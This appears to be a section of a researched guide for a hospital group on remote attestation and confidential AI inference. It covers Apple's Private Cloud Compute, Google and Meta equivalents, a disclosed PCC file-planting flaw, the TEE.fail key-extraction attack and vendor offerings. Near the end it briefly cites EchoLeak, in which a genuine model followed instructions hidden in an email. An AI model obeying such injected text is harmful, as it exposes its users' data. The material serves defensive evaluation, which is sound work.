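If a vendor will not answer a question, the group should plan for the worse answer. For shared servers, it should assume that an intruder who escapes from another customer's sandbox could reach whatever is in the group's sandbox. The group would then tell staff to remove names and patient numbers from a spreadsheet before they upload it for analysis. That takes the ward manager a few minutes and would limit what an intruder could learn from the ward's complaints.

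## Using remote attestation to check which software handles the data

Even a detailed written answer leaves the hospital group relying on the vendor's word. With remote attestation, a server's hardware signs a statement of which software is running, and the customer's computer can check it before sending any data.

Private AI services let the server decrypt the ward manager's question, and use attestation to show which software can read it. Homomorphic encryption could let the server answer without decrypting the question, but it is far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI servers, cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second this way, so a 300-token summary of the complaints would take 25 minutes.

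### How a client checks a server

The check depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operating system and hypervisor cannot read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and NVIDIA's recent AI chips have a similar mode. Designs differ in detail, but if Copilot's model ran in a TEE, the ward manager's laptop could check it like this:

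1. Before releasing a new build of the server's software, the vendor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The vendor enters the hash in a public log.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the result into a running value: new value = H(old value ‖ H(piece)), where H is the hash function. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on the order of loading.
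3. The server creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE. The laptop sends a random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement and the server's public key.
4. The laptop checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches a build in the log.
5. The laptop encrypts the question with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the server's public key. Only the machine that holds the private key can read the question. If any check has failed, the laptop sends nothing.

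*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the server "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE". This evidence doesn't cover anything the server loads after launch.

The log of software builds stops a vendor from quietly giving one customer a different build. Most logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value represents the whole log. Nobody can alter an old entry without changing that value. Proving that a build is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

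A dishonest operator could still show the hospital group one version of the log and everyone else another. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), detecting this requires someone other than the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare the versions they see. A log also provides no evidence about events that were never recorded in it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

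Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device, is the fullest public example. When Apple announced it in June 2024, it promised that devices would send data only to servers, called nodes, that could prove they were running "publicly listed software" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Each node processes a request in memory and keeps no user data afterwards. Apple's staff should have no privileged access to a running node, and an attacker should not be able to single out one person's requests.

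Apple publishes the software of every production build, along with a security guide and some source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment that runs on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, download a build, start it in a virtual machine, query a demonstration model and modify the software. The environment adapts the kernel and the start-up process, so it is not an exact copy of a production node. It also cannot show how Apple runs its servers, so Apple commissions quarterly audit reports on how it sets up nodes. The auditors give no opinion on its AI services.

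On 8 June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where nodes use Intel processors, NVIDIA AI chips and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still approves all the software and keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to fake a node. But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that users now depend on more vendors, firmware and supply chains. A fault in one of these could still expose data on a genuine node. Apple planned to add the full protections gradually over the summer.

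#### CVE-2026-20685

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a flaw in the program that prepares a PCC node when it starts. An attacker with a privileged position on the network could use the flaw to place files on the node with full administrator rights, and the files remained there when the node began normal operation.

In a test, Selmanaj redirected some of a node's logs to an outside server. The logs included each request's arrival time, the application that sent it, the type of task, and the number of input and output tokens, but not the text. Selmanaj used only Apple's research environment, and The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) notes that the published work reported no compromise of production servers. Apple rated the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10, fixed it and paid $150,000.

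The altered node and a clean one looked the same in every attestation field that Selmanaj could inspect. Attestation covered the installed software, but the planted files were settings that the software read later. A user's device would probably have trusted the altered node.

Publishing the source code helped expose the mistake, though. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), one of the checks that could have prevented the attack was an empty function in Apple's code. Nobody outside Microsoft can look for such a gap in Copilot's servers.

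### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings. It runs on AMD's TEEs and Google's own AI chips. Relays run by other companies hide where a request came from, and anonymous tokens keep sign-in separate from the model.

The security consultancy NCC Group examined the architecture, the relay and the library that sets up encrypted sessions, according to InfoQ (2025). The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that timing differences in the relay could, under certain conditions, have revealed which user was behind a request. Google judged the risk low because traffic from many users adds noise, which is a fair argument at busy times but weaker when few people are using the service.

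*OpenPcc* describes Google's system as hard to verify because it is closed source and there are no binaries to inspect, so outsiders cannot examine it as Selmanaj examined Apple's. A customer can use an attested measurement to check that the software is the build Google approved, but not to find out what that build does.

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp's AI features could summarise messages that Meta is not supposed to be able to read. Cloudflare keeps a log of the software, and Fastly relays requests to hide the senders from Meta, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The log also covers the instructions given to the LLM. This would be useful in a workplace assistant, where changing the instructions can alter what the model does with a document.

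Two outside audits of WhatsApp's Private Inference found 49 problems, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. NCC Group found 21, and the security firm Trail of Bits found 28, eight of which it rated as high severity. One was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness, so an old report might have passed as a current one. The random number in the steps above is meant to prevent this. Meta fixed the problems before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input the hardware does not measure can become a vulnerability, as happened in Apple's case.

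| | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Apple | Google | Meta |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production build, some source code and a test environment | Audit report and technical brief | Two audit reports and a log of software and LLM instructions |
| Weakness on record | Settings outside the attestation exposed details of requests | Timing in the relay could identify users | Attestation could have accepted an old report |
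| Response | Fixed; $150,000 reward | Judged low risk | Fixed before launch |

Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of effort into its review of Meta and published the result. A shorter list from a narrower review would be less reassuring, so the length of Meta's list is no reason to rank Meta last.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is trustworthy only if the key that signs the reports stays secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack exploits the server's memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext and so leaks patterns.

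An attacker with an extracted key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI work outside any TEE. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail works on current servers, while two similar attacks published shortly before it, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

AMD replied that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Intel took the same position on its own processors. The researchers suggested software countermeasures but expected them to add a lot of overhead. Nobody has reported a real attack using the method.

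The makers' position is reasonable if the customer fears a remote intruder. But vendors also present attestation as protection against the company that runs the servers, which has physical access to all of them. An outsider might also be able to sign false reports without entering a data centre, by using a key taken from a server they own. The attacker would still have to route the hospital group's traffic to the machine presenting the false reports, which is easy for the operator but hard for an outsider.

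One response is to prove where a machine is as well as what it runs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes this for confidential virtual machines. Apple's ledger of Google hardware has a similar purpose, because a machine that is not in the ledger should fail the check even if its signature is valid.

Flaws in the processors' own code are easier to deal with. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several since 2023, including a weakness that Google found in how AMD processors verify updates. The manufacturer can usually fix these flaws with new firmware, and a client can refuse any server whose report shows outdated firmware.

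### What it would settle for a workplace assistant

If Microsoft published Copilot's server software and offered attestation for it, the hospital group could answer for itself some of the questions it now has to ask Microsoft.

| Question | What attestation and published code could show | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Which token does Copilot present to Microsoft Graph? | Whether the running code uses the signed-in user's | Whether Graph checks the token properly |
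| Can the vendor's staff read prompts on the server? | Whether the running build allows it | Access through other services that handle the text |
| Which model answers? | Which model files the server loaded | How the model reacts to hidden instructions |
| What isolates the code interpreter? | The engine and its version | Unknown flaws, and any service nearby that is not attested |
| Has the vendor withdrawn a fix? | That an older build is running again | Whether the fix worked |

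In November 2025, AWS rolled back its first repair of AgentCore's sandbox mode. A public log could have revealed the rollback to customers within hours if the repair was part of the measured software and not a setting elsewhere in the network.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* distinguishes attesting a program's identity from attesting its behaviour. Ordinary attestation covers only identity, and people trust the program to behave well because they know which program it is. The code that let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in early 2026 was Microsoft's own release, so the servers would have passed attestation throughout. A researcher who had access to the build and examined it might have found the fault sooner, as Selmanaj did at Apple.

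Access rules are data, so they are outside the measurement too, and a perfectly attested Copilot would still show the porter an overshared file.

Attestation also does not prevent prompt injection. In the EchoLeak attack, the genuine model on genuine servers followed instructions in an email. The hospital group could learn from a log of model files that Microsoft had changed the model, which is a good reason to repeat its injection tests. But a model's hash does not show how easily an attacker can mislead it.

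### Who offers it today

No major workplace assistant appears to offer its customers attestation as of early December 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey, found no TEE-protected model service in the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI or Amazon Bedrock. Google and Amazon do sell TEEs to customers who want to run their own software in them.

Azure has a preview of confidential inference, and Anthropic has published a design paper, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Microsoft does not appear to have brought the Azure preview to Copilot. Smaller providers such as Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud already offer confidential inference, so the hospital group could build a separate tool on one of them for its most sensitive text. That tool would lack Copilot's built-in search of mail and files.

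OpenAI has come closest among the large vendors. On 25 November 2026 it began testing Private Inference, which processes prompts in "attested confidential environments", with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the feature is an alpha with an API preview and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design. Customers therefore do not yet know whether they will get a public log and inspectable builds, as with Apple, or only a signature on software they cannot examine.

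OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are related to attestation and easy to confuse with it. Both look for misuse across many requests without showing the content to the companies' staff, and they rely on storage or encryption keys that the customer controls. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that the vendor's software still has to unlock and read the data, so a promise that employees won't see it doesn't cover the vendor's systems. When that comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

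### What stands in the way

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, names the main challenges as trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are difficult because staff who cannot see flagged text cannot judge whether the flag was right. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that in Private Safety Processing, the company sees only the type of activity and its severity, and a customer who wants to contest a decision can choose to share the content. Incidents are also harder to handle because engineers cannot simply look inside a failing server.

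Updates create work for whoever checks the builds. If an assistant had 12 services and each changed weekly, the log would gain 624 builds a year. The laptop could compare hashes automatically, but people or their tools would have to examine what had changed, and no hospital could do that alone.

Checking the software is also harder when several companies run it, and some Copilot requests now leave Microsoft's servers. Berry (2026) reports that Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor in June, so OpenAI's infrastructure can handle some Copilot requests, as Anthropic's already could. A complete check would need all three companies to publish their builds and attest their servers.

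Vendors have said much less publicly about search indexes, which may be the hardest part. A PCC node can discard a user's data after each request, but an assistant has to keep an index of the hospital group's 2 million files, along with chat histories and audit records. It also has to identify users to apply their permissions, whereas Apple, Google and Meta all try to hide the user's identity from the servers that run the model. An assistant could combine the two approaches by identifying the ward manager during the search, then sending only the question and the retrieved text anonymously to an attested model server.

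*Beyond Training* rates attested inference as achievable in the near term because the hardware is ready and vendors mainly have to build it into their products. It suggests that vendors could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. That estimate covers only the call to the model. Attesting the code interpreter would be a sensible next step, since a fresh virtual machine that keeps no data resembles a PCC node. Hardware supply may slow even attested inference, as OpenAI says it is still acquiring confidential-computing capacity.

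If the hospital group joins a pilot, it should find out which program performs the check. A web page controlled by the vendor is a poor choice, because the vendor could change the check along with the server. The group should use a client that it installs and controls, and ask the vendor for a test server running a build that is missing from the log. The client should refuse to send that server anything. If it sends data anyway, attestation is not protecting the group's data, however secure the hardware is.
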